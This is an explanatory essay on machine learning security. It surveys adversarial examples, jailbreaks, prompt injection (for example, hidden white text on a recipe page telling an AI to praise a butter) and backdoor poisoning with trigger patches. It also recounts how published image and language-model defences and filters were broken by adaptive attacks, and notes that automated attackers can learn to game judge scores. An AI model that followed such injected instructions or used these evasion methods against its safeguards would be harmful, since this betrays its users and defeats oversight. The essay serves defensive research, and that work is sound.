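# From a catalogue of attacks to a predictive theory of machine learning security

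## What a theory of security would have to predict

Machine learning security, also called adversarial machine learning, is the study of how people can deliberately make learning systems misbehave and how to stop them. It differs from ordinary software security because a trained model follows rules learned from data, not written by a programmer, and an attacker can exploit those rules even when the surrounding code has no bugs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which traces demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and the first known tampering with training data to 2006.

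Since then, researchers have produced many attacks, but they have rarely predicted, before testing, how often a given attack will succeed against a given system and what resources the attacker will need. A bank would want such a prediction when deciding whether to let an AI agent (a language model that can take actions, such as sending messages) read its customers' email.

### Four kinds of attack

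An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. For example, an attacker can shift the colour of every pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small for a person to notice. If the attacker chooses the shifts well, an image classifier (a model that assigns pictures to categories) labels the photograph "toaster".

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot trained never to swear might do so when a user asks it to play a character who swears.

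In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. For example, a recipe page might contain white text on a white background that instructs any AI to end its summary by praising a particular butter. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in a September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model's release) that one email with hidden instructions can go to a thousand inboxes and work on the agent reading each one.

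Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. For example, an attacker adds a few hundred pictures of dogs to the training set, each with a small yellow square in the corner and the label "cat". The trained model labels ordinary dogs correctly but labels any dog with a yellow square a cat. Researchers use the term "backdoor" for a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Poisoning can also be cruder and make the model worse at everything.

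### What the attacker may do

Whether any of these attacks "works" depends on what the attacker is allowed to try. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of security is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker could refute the claim that a classifier is robust by swapping a picture of a cat for one of a toaster, or by changing the model's parameters, while a defender could protect the claim by dismissing every successful attack as unfair. Once the threat model is stated, the defender has to accept any successful attack within it. An attack outside it does not break the defence, though it may still teach people something useful about the system.

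For images, the usual restriction is an lp bound, which limits the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′. The value of p determines how distance is measured. The l0 distance is the number of pixels that changed, l2 is the ordinary straight-line distance that combines all the changes, and l∞ (l-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. The most familiar setting is l∞ with a limit of 8/255. A digital image typically stores each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

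Once the bound ε is set, robustness can be defined as a number. Let f be the model, y the correct label and L the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. The worst case for each image x is the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ within distance ε of x, and robustness is measured by averaging this maximum over images. Computing the maximum exactly is usually intractable, so researchers run the best attacks they have and report the resulting loss. This can overstate robustness, because a better attack might find a higher loss.

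Real attackers do not obey lp bounds, and Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited. They argue for keeping it because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under less restricted ones. Robustness to lp-bounded changes is a necessary condition for security that people can measure.

Language models have no comparable bound. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the bound made sense for images because the right answer depends on the input. If an image of a cat is changed into an image of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A harmful answer from a chatbot is a failure whatever the user typed, so every possible text is a candidate attack. Success is also harder to score because "harmful" has no formal definition. Evaluators commonly ask a second language model to judge, and that model can itself be wrong or open to attack. Prompt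 injection is somewhat easier to score when the hidden instruction demands a concrete action, such as sending an email, because a program can check whether the action happened. Rando and colleagues note that even the well-defined image problem remains largely unsolved.

The threat model must also specify whether the attacker knows about the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, and it can succeed much more often than an attack designed without it. In January 2025, the *Technical Blog* of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, reported tests on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing prompt injection succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on one set of tasks and testing them on another. The best new attack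 succeeded 81% of the time.

Those percentages are attack success rates, a term used for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of targets (requests, tasks or scenarios) on which at least one attempt succeeds. In Anthropic's September tests, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or about two thirds. A buyer told only the first figure may make a different decision about the product than one told only the second.

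### What a catalogue leaves out

The NIST taxonomy is a good example of an attack catalogue, which lists and classifies demonstrated attacks. It separates predictive systems, such as image classifiers, from generative ones, such as chatbots. Within each group, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It lists adversarial examples as "evasion" (NISTAML.022), backdoor poisoning as NISTAML.023, and instructions hidden in web pages or email as "indirect prompt injection" (NISTAML.015). It puts jailbreaks under attacks that the user types in directly.

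The taxonomy is useful because researchers need shared terms to compare results, and Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. It also helps engineers rule out attacks. For example, backdoor poisoning normally requires control over both the training data and the later inputs, so a company that can vouch for its data, code and suppliers is less exposed to it. The taxonomy also lists known mitigations, often with the reasons they fall short.

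But suppose the engineer wants to know how often indirect prompt injection will succeed against a model due out next month, or how much a certain filter will reduce that rate. The entry describes techniques and partial remedies. The figures the taxonomy does give are results for particular systems. Recent attacks on classifiers typically needed fewer than 1,000 queries, and a small set of fixed questions extracted over 60% of the hidden prompts from certain language models. The taxonomy offers no rule for applying such figures to a different system. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the widely used learning algorithms come with no proofs of security, that results from different papers are routinely impossible to compare, and that designing mitigations is "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process".

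The part on privacy contains an exception, differential privacy, which adds randomness to a computation so that its output reveals little about any single record. A parameter, again called ε but with a new meaning, limits how much the presence of one record can change the probability of any output. This definition implies a maximum success rate for every attacker, including those nobody has thought of yet. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts from even odds and guesses whether a record was in the data can be right at most about 73% of the time. This maximum rises with ε. At ε = 19.61, the value that Vassilev and colleagues give for the 2020 US Census release, the same formula allows a success rate of almost 100%.

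A taxonomy of attacks is not meant to be a theory, but it does support the crude prediction that the next language model will be vulnerable to at least one of the listed attacks. Although this prediction is probably correct, it is nearly useless for choosing between two models because it is the same for both.

### Listing, explaining and predicting

Knowledge about attacks comes at three levels. People can list the attacks, explain why an attack works, and predict a quantity for a model, an attack or a budget that nobody has yet tested. A good explanation is often not enough to make such a prediction.

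Prompt injection has an accepted explanation, but that explanation does not predict how often attacks will succeed. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. The explanation accounts for why the attack works on models from different developers, and it suggests remedies that separate instructions from data. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic reported that the same automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.31% against Claude Sonnet 5. Both models take instructions and data in one stream, so the explanation does not account for the twentyfold difference between them.

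Four questions are enough to test whether a claim is predictive: what quantity does it predict, over what range of models, attackers and budgets, how precisely, and what result would refute it? The claim "Newer models resist prompt injection better" does badly on all four, and a determined advocate could defend it against almost any evidence. The claim "On these 40 scenarios, this attacker will succeed in 5 to 10% of attempts against the next model" is specific enough that a test could refute it the day the model ships.

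The question about range applies even to claims about a single named model. In July Anthropic reported that 0.56% of attempts to attack Opus 5 in Gray Swan's coding scenarios succeeded. The September figure was 2.68%. In between, Anthropic had begun to count the effect of its safety filters, which pass suspicious requests to an older model. For Opus 5, 57% of the requests that got a valid response went to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack, and this probably accounts for most of the rise. Anyone forecasting the success rate against "Opus 5" would have had to specify whether they meant the model alone or the whole system around it.

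How exact a forecast must be depends largely on its purpose. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten may still help someone estimate costs if attackers' budgets differ by a factor of a million, but that error is too large for deciding whether a product meets a limit of 1%.

### A small prediction and where it fails

The simplest real prediction in the subject concerns persistence. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. Say that each attempt succeeds with probability p. Then each fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

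1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a defence stops 99% of single attempts, so that p = 0.01, an attacker who makes 100 attempts gets through with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker's chance of success reaches 50% at the 69th attempt. The claim "blocks 99% of attacks" can therefore be true of a product that a patient attacker will usually beat. To keep the attacker's overall chance over 100 attempts to 1%, the defence would have to stop about 99.99% of single attempts.

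The formula answers the four questions well. It uses a single measurement of p to predict, to within sampling error, the share of targets broken within k attempts, for any k. It assumes that attempts are independent and that p is the same for every target and every attempt. Either assumption could be false, and at least one is if measured success at large k differs from the predicted curve.

Several published tests allow the comparison. Besides the results from CAISI and Anthropic, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an earlier Claude model at three budgets.

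| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts per target | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | about 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, web browsing (Anthropic, July 2026) | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% (81 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5, coding (Anthropic, September 2026) | 2.68% | 200 | over 99% | 68% (27 of 40) |

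The formula predicts too high a success rate every time, usually by a wide margin. This is probably because it assumes that p is the same for every target. Some targets are much harder than others, and for any given average p, unequal probabilities lower the overall success rate. CAISI's result could arise this way, since the average would be exactly 80% if attacks always succeeded within 25 attempts on four tasks and never did on a fifth. The attempts may also not be independent. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, while one whose account the provider closes after the tenth try does worse.

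The error is easy to miss at small budgets. The formula fits the first row fairly well, and a researcher who had stopped at ten attempts might have concluded that it holds generally. It also comes close for Opus 5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark in the September card, where the success rate was 0.4% for single attempts and 3.6% for ten attempts, compared with the formula's 3.9%. When p and k are both small, almost any account of repeated attempts gives roughly k times p, so agreement there is weak evidence for the formula.

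A deeper limitation, which better arithmetic would not remove, is that the formula cannot predict p. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. The same formula gives that result, but an attacker does not pick inputs at random, so p depends on the attacker as much as on the model. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of its coding attacker, for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5, on the same 40 scenarios, success per attempt rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The formula can extend a measured p from one attempt to many, but it cannot be used to calculate the second rate from the first, or to find p for a model that nobody has attacked yet.

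## How defences have been proposed and broken since 2013

In 2013 Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their colleagues described adversarial examples in two separate papers, and researchers have proposed defences ever since. A typical defence paper reports how many images the defended model still labels correctly under attack, and readers take that figure as a forecast of how well the model will resist untried attacks. Other researchers later checked many of these forecasts, and most were far too high.

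Most attacks on image classifiers, and most tests of defences, use the gradient. For an image, this is a list with one number for each colour value, which gives how quickly the loss would rise if that value increased. An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute it. In the standard method, projected gradient descent, the attacker starts near the original image and repeats one step many times:

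new x′ = Proj(x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y))).

Here ∇L is the gradient and α is a small step size, so each colour value moves slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. Proj then pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.

In a 2019 keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini reviewed the defences published at six conferences from 2016 to 2018. Carlini marked four of the six groups "broken", one mostly broken and one partly broken. The talk proposed measuring progress by how much people had learned instead of how much robustness they had gained. Carlini listed a lesson from each of four rounds up to early 2018, but put only three question marks for 2019.

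### Defences that hid the gradient

The most important of those lessons came from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which re-examined the defences at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Of the 13 defence papers there, nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven of the nine got their good results because the attacker could not use the model's gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model stated in its own paper. They tested all nine papers, so the result does not come from picking easy targets.

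A hidden gradient misleads people much as wide, flat steps cut into a hill would mislead someone trying to climb it in fog by feeling the slope underfoot. The ground feels level everywhere, but the summit is still there. The gradient attack stalls and measured robustness is high, but the misclassified images remain within distance ε, and an attacker who finds the direction by some other means will reach them.

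One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a string of ones and zeros, which changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. Its reported accuracy under attack was 50% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if the jumps were smooth, and accuracy fell to 0%. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so that a gradient computed for one random choice was wrong for the next. Its reported accuracy was 32.8%, and its designers thought a stronger attack over many random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over such choices, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. Other defences passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

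Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence hides its gradient. These include a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, random guessing that finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none, and an attacker who still fails when allowed to change the image without limit. The original results for thermometer encoding showed another sign. Combined with a second defence, the encoding kept 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to the model, but only 67% against adversarial images made on a different model without that access. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so 80% could not have been the worst case. Athalye and colleagues' stronger attack cut accuracy to 30%.

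These signs have some predictive value. Before anyone had written the attack that broke thermometer encoding, a careful reader could have predicted from the published results that the defence would fail, but not how far its accuracy would drop.

### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, researchers became much more likely to attack their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke every one. Only three of the thirteen papers had lacked a serious adaptive attack, according to Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*

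Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, so the fact that they broke all thirteen is not an estimate of the failure rate for all published defences. They did report every defence they initially selected, so they did not leave out any they couldn't break.

Among the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All was the clearest case of a hidden gradient, and its designers hid it deliberately. Each layer of the network keeps only its k largest signals and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which signals survive, so the loss jumps and the gradient is valid only within a very small region. The designers combined this with adversarial training, which teaches a model on attacked images, and reported 50.0% accuracy under attack at the usual limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over thousands of slightly altered copies of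 each image and reduced accuracy to 0.16%, which is lower than adversarial training alone would have achieved.

Other failures had less to do with the gradient. One defence flagged an image as an attack if adding random noise changed the model's scores too much. In its original evaluation, it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then made adversarial images whose scores resembled those of ordinary images, and it detected none of them. Another defence was so random that it misclassified the same unaltered image 5 to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who keeps resubmitting the image has a better than even chance of a misclassification within 14 tries.

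Carlini was gloomy about the thirteen defences and partly blamed publication incentives. Many of the papers included long arguments that their defences did not hide gradients, but Carlini concluded that they did. Tramèr and colleagues had needed no new technical tools to break the defences, although no single attack would have beaten all thirteen. They had to study each defence, guess its weak point and tune the attack to it. By 2020 an experienced attacker could predict fairly safely that a new defence without a proof would fail, but still had to break it to learn which attack would work and how far accuracy would fall.

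### What survived

Adversarial training is the main defence that withstood later attacks. At each training step, the developer runs a short attack on the current version of the model and then trains the model to label the altered images correctly. The goal is to find the parameters that minimise the worst-case loss, averaged over images, which is the quantity that defines robustness. The short attack, typically ten gradient steps, approximates the worst case. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that these extra steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

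In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences and could not disprove the robustness claimed for adversarial training. Under their attacks, the model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to about 8/255. The only other defence they did not break was a variant that needs less compute, which kept 15% accuracy at half that limit.

The figure has risen slowly since. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, and found that the best reached 75.28% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the best reached 62.12%, at the smaller limit of 4/255. Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The best one on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary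 model. On ImageNet the figures are 78.8% and 91.0%. As of July 2026, the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

After more than a decade, the best model on the standard test problem still mislabels about a quarter of the images when an attacker may change each colour value by 3%. Its true accuracy could be lower than the reported 75.28%, because the leaderboard relies on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and nobody can rule out a better one. Athalye and colleagues also warned that training a model against l∞ changes gives it only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

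Bartoldson and colleagues forecast how far this approach can go. They trained models of many sizes on datasets of different size and quality, fitted a formula to the results and used it to predict robustness for untried combinations. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much computation developers use. Even reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced chips. In a small study, people also mislabelled about 10% of the attacked images, because the attack had sometimes changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted, so a perfect score on this benchmark would be meaningless. The forecast applies to the training methods of 2024, and a better method could beat it.

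In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared this record with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher chosen through a public competition among cryptographers. Carlini said that cryptographers had arrived at a "basically perfect" cipher in under six years. Researchers had by then worked on adversarial examples for longer than that and were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. Carlini did see some progress. People had learned how to evaluate a defence properly if they tried hard, and certified defences, which come with a proof, had begun to work on ImageNet.

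The comparison with cryptography is a little unfair to machine learning, because the designers of an image classifier have to match human judgements that nobody can write down as a formula. Cipher designers can choose any function that scrambles a message well and lets the right person unscramble it. This difference helps explain the slow progress, but it doesn't make a company that relies on a broken defence any safer.

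### Language models made the problem harder

Much of the field has since moved to language models, where Rando and colleagues argue that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The problems are harder to define because an attacker may type anything and "harmful" has no formal meaning.

The problems are harder to solve for text because it comes in separate units. An attacker can make a pixel 3% brighter but cannot make a word 3% different, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks. Rando and colleagues point out that people often find stronger jailbreaks than automated searches do, for example through role play or long conversations. The lack of strong automated attacks also makes defence harder, because adversarial training needs one to run at every step. Developers instead mostly train their models on attacks they already know about.

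Evaluation has also become harder. For an image classifier, a program compares the model's answer with the correct label. For a jailbreak, researchers first searched the output for certain phrases, and later asked a second language model to judge whether the answer was harmful. Besides being open to attack themselves, these automated judges have two further faults, according to Rando and colleagues:

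- Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. This makes attacks look stronger than they are.
- If a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, the two probably share blind spots. The judge then misses the same harmful answers as the filter, and the defence gets a nearly perfect score.

These errors run in both directions, so a fixed adjustment can't correct for them. Human judges are only a partial remedy, since people without expert knowledge can't tell whether instructions for making a weapon would work. Testing for harmful answers also doesn't measure whether the defended model is still useful, because a model that refuses every request would pass.

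Data poisoning changed in similar ways. Researchers measured a backdoor in an image classifier by counting how often the trigger produced the wrong label. An attacker might want the trigger in a language model to produce misinformation or harmful advice, which is harder to score. Developers also train language models in several stages, and a later stage can overwrite what an attacker planted in an earlier one. Measuring the effect properly requires training one model on the poisoned data and another on clean data, but a single training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

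Rando and colleagues propose that researchers state whether they aim to expose a real danger or to gain scientific understanding. They say an attack on a vaguely defined problem can serve the first aim, provided the harm is clear. For scientific understanding, they recommend smaller problems with formal definitions, such as a jailbreak in which the attacker may add only a prefix of fixed length.

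The toy problem gave researchers a defence that survived and a figure they could follow from 47% to 75%. No one can track progress on jailbreaks in the same way, because the models, judges and permitted attacks differ from paper to paper. One objection is that the vague problems are the real ones, and that the field is right to have left its toy problems behind. Carlini, also one of Rando's co-authors, had some sympathy for this view in the 2022 talk, which asked for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

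Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to define what a chatbot must never explain, and even harder to test whether it complies, because a user can split a forbidden question into several innocent ones. They are responding to a more hopeful view that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, since a chatbot could always refuse to explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must still recognise cats.

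### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations repeated the exercise of 2018 and 2020 for language models. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested with a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose automated attack not adapted to the defence.

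Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attack: gradient methods, a language model trained by trial and error to write attacks, a search that repeatedly varied the most promising attempts, and a competition with over 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
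| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI Detector | above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check based on a secret | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

Some of the changes were very large. A fixed set of attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and the reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%. MetaSecAlign shows what goes wrong when developers copy only half of adversarial training. It trained the model on prepared attacks, whereas the method that survived for images creates new attacks against the model as it learns. Filters failed because many successful injections read like ordinary workplace notes, so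 a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

People were still the best attackers in this study. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also checked every successful attack by hand, because an automated attacker that learns from a judge's scores may learn to earn high scores without causing any harm.

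The study shows that these defences can be broken, but it was not designed to measure how much effort the attacks require. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a large amount of computation and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence score. The percentages also come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% does not prove it is the best of the twelve defences.

Carlini was an author of the 2018, 2020 and 2025 studies, and Tramèr of the last two, but there is some evidence that the results don't depend on a few unusually skilled attackers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues tested eight published defences against prompt injection and bypassed them all, with success rates above 50%.

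### The tests of 2026

Several teams tested defences and newer models again in 2026, mostly against prompt injection. Adaptive attacks still succeeded more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varied a lot. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence of its own, tested existing defences including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. On one small model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had done best against fixed attacks, including these three. Nasr and colleagues had reached success rates between 71% and 96% against the same three. The models and attackers differed, so the success rate depends on more than the defence.

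*BrowseSafe++* (2026) gives an example of how little a fixed test can predict. It evaluates seven web-browsing AI agents on 1,024 tasks. The attacker started with an existing injection and could revise it, with up to 64 attempts per task.

| Agent | Original injection | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
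| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

A buyer who looked only at the original injections would have preferred Kimi K2 to Sonnet 5, even though adaptive attacks succeeded three times as often against Kimi K2. Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, adaptive attacks succeeded 40.57% of the time when the aim was only to change the agent's answer, but 7.90% when the agent had to change something in an application. A company whose agent can only read and summarise therefore faces a different risk from one whose agent can also place orders.

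One kind of defence held in a test from April. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to make a model reveal secrets placed in its instructions. It made more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations of defences, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The exception was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, and no secret got through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, but a secret is probably unusually easy to check for, because the programmer knows in advance what must not appear, and nobody can write a similar check for "harmful advice".

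### Average and worst cases

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack, which is the most common reply to this record, but they distinguish average-case progress from worst-case progress. Average-case progress means that typical attacks succeed less often, while worst-case progress means that the strongest attack allowed by the threat model succeeds less often. They think the field has made some average-case progress and hardly any worst-case progress. A model that stops 999 of 1,000 known jailbreaks does very well on average, but an attacker needs only the remaining one and can share it with others.

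A Google DeepMind study from November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues), allows a closer look at this claim. The researchers built 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries, through prompt injection, to make an agent call a tool unrelated to the user's task. They chose mostly harmless actions, such as logging someone's blood pressure, so that a model could not pass just by recognising danger. A program checked whether the agent had called the attacker's chosen tool with the right details, so the study needed no judge. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts in total per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

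| Defending model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

The newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the study's strongest attacker in 66% of scenarios, up from 1%. Three models from other developers, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted the same attacker in just 1%. On this evidence, the view that worst-case security has barely improved looks too pessimistic, at least for prompt injection. But 66% should not be read as the worst case, because a stronger attacker might succeed more often. Three weaker attackers failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, and a tester who had only those attackers might have declared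 the problem solved.

The results are another test of the simple formula for repeated attempts, which assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. From the figures at 150 attempts, the formula predicts resistance at 320 attempts of 8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 10% for 3.8 Flash and 74% for Gemini 4 Argon. The measured figures were 6%, 10% and 66%. The formula works well for the two Flash models but overestimates Argon's resistance, perhaps because the attacking agents learned from their failures. With only 100 scenarios, chance may account for some of the difference.

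Forecasting how well next year's model will withstand attacks also requires forecasting next year's attacker. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model's score on a separate test of hacking ability may indicate how good it will be at carrying out prompt injection. They compared only five attacking models, so the link is worth investigating but not established.

They also switched off the safeguards that normally surround the Gemini models, such as filters. Many developers argue that several layers of safeguards, even imperfect ones, can make attacks take too much effort to be worthwhile. *Beyond Pattern Matching* similarly argues that several independent checks are harder to evade at once than one stronger check. Past results give some reason to doubt this. Athalye and colleagues noted that combinations of image defences were usually not much stronger than their strongest part, and Nasr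 and colleagues still got past several filters combined. Rando and colleagues agree that layered systems have protected users, but worry that outsiders cannot properly test systems that are complicated and secret.

Kurakin and colleagues ran one smaller test with the safeguards on. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, they broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. With the safeguards off, the same attacker had broken the same model in about 89% of the main scenarios within 150 attempts. The safeguards may explain much of that difference, but the scenarios and the number of attempts changed too. To measure how many extra attempts an attacker needs because of the safeguards, someone would have to run the same attacker on the same scenarios with the safeguards on and then off.

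## Why the field publishes more attacks than explanations

Someone who publishes an attack needs only one success, and the result stays true even if the developer repairs the system the next day. Someone who publishes a defence claims that no attack within the threat model will succeed, and one counterexample refutes that. A general explanation of why attacks work carries the same risk, because it covers cases that nobody has tried. Researchers who want lasting results therefore have a good reason to publish attacks, and they know this after a decade of broken defences.

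### Claims that no observation can refute

The problem is older than machine learning security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the fact that calling a system secure is a claim about the future. A single break refutes that claim, but nothing can refute the claim that a system is insecure, because no one can observe that a break will never come. Even a system that has gone ten years without a break may not yet have faced an attacker able to break it.

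The same holds for claims about safeguards. To say that a safeguard is sufficient is to say that no system with it will ever come to harm, and one broken system that has it refutes the claim. To say that a safeguard is necessary is to say that every system without it will eventually come to harm. Refuting that would require a system that lacks the safeguard and will never come to harm, but nobody can show that a system will never come to harm. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the rule that passwords must be longer. Observation therefore can't remove a safeguard from the list of things everyone must do, though new attacks can add to it.

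In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot (2017) expect scientific claims to be consistent, open to refutation and able to predict more over time, and they find that security research often falls short. In 1978, for example, two researchers recommended that passwords include capitals, digits and symbols, assuming that people would then choose more random strings. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to check whether the composition rule worked. Organisations enforced the composition rule for three decades before measurements showed that it did not have the predicted effect.

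Herley and van Oorschot dispute the view of some researchers that security can't be a science like others because its opponents adapt. They argue that biologists study germs that evolve, and that most sciences lack laws as neat as those of physics.

Herley's argument applies only to claims without a time limit. The claim "this model is vulnerable to prompt injection" can never be refuted, but the prediction "this attacker will succeed in 5 to 10% of attempts this month" can turn out too high or too low. So the asymmetry doesn't prevent a theory from predicting attack success rates.

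### Counting the papers

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, tried to measure the imbalance. Zhang took 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, surveys that organise a mature research area, and sorted the works they cite by main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 (189 to 90) for papers from security venues and 1.12 to 1 (332 to 297) for those from AI venues. Zhang also counted the attacks and defences cited in 21 other surveys. The ratio averaged 2.15 to 1 across the 15 surveys for which it could be calculated.

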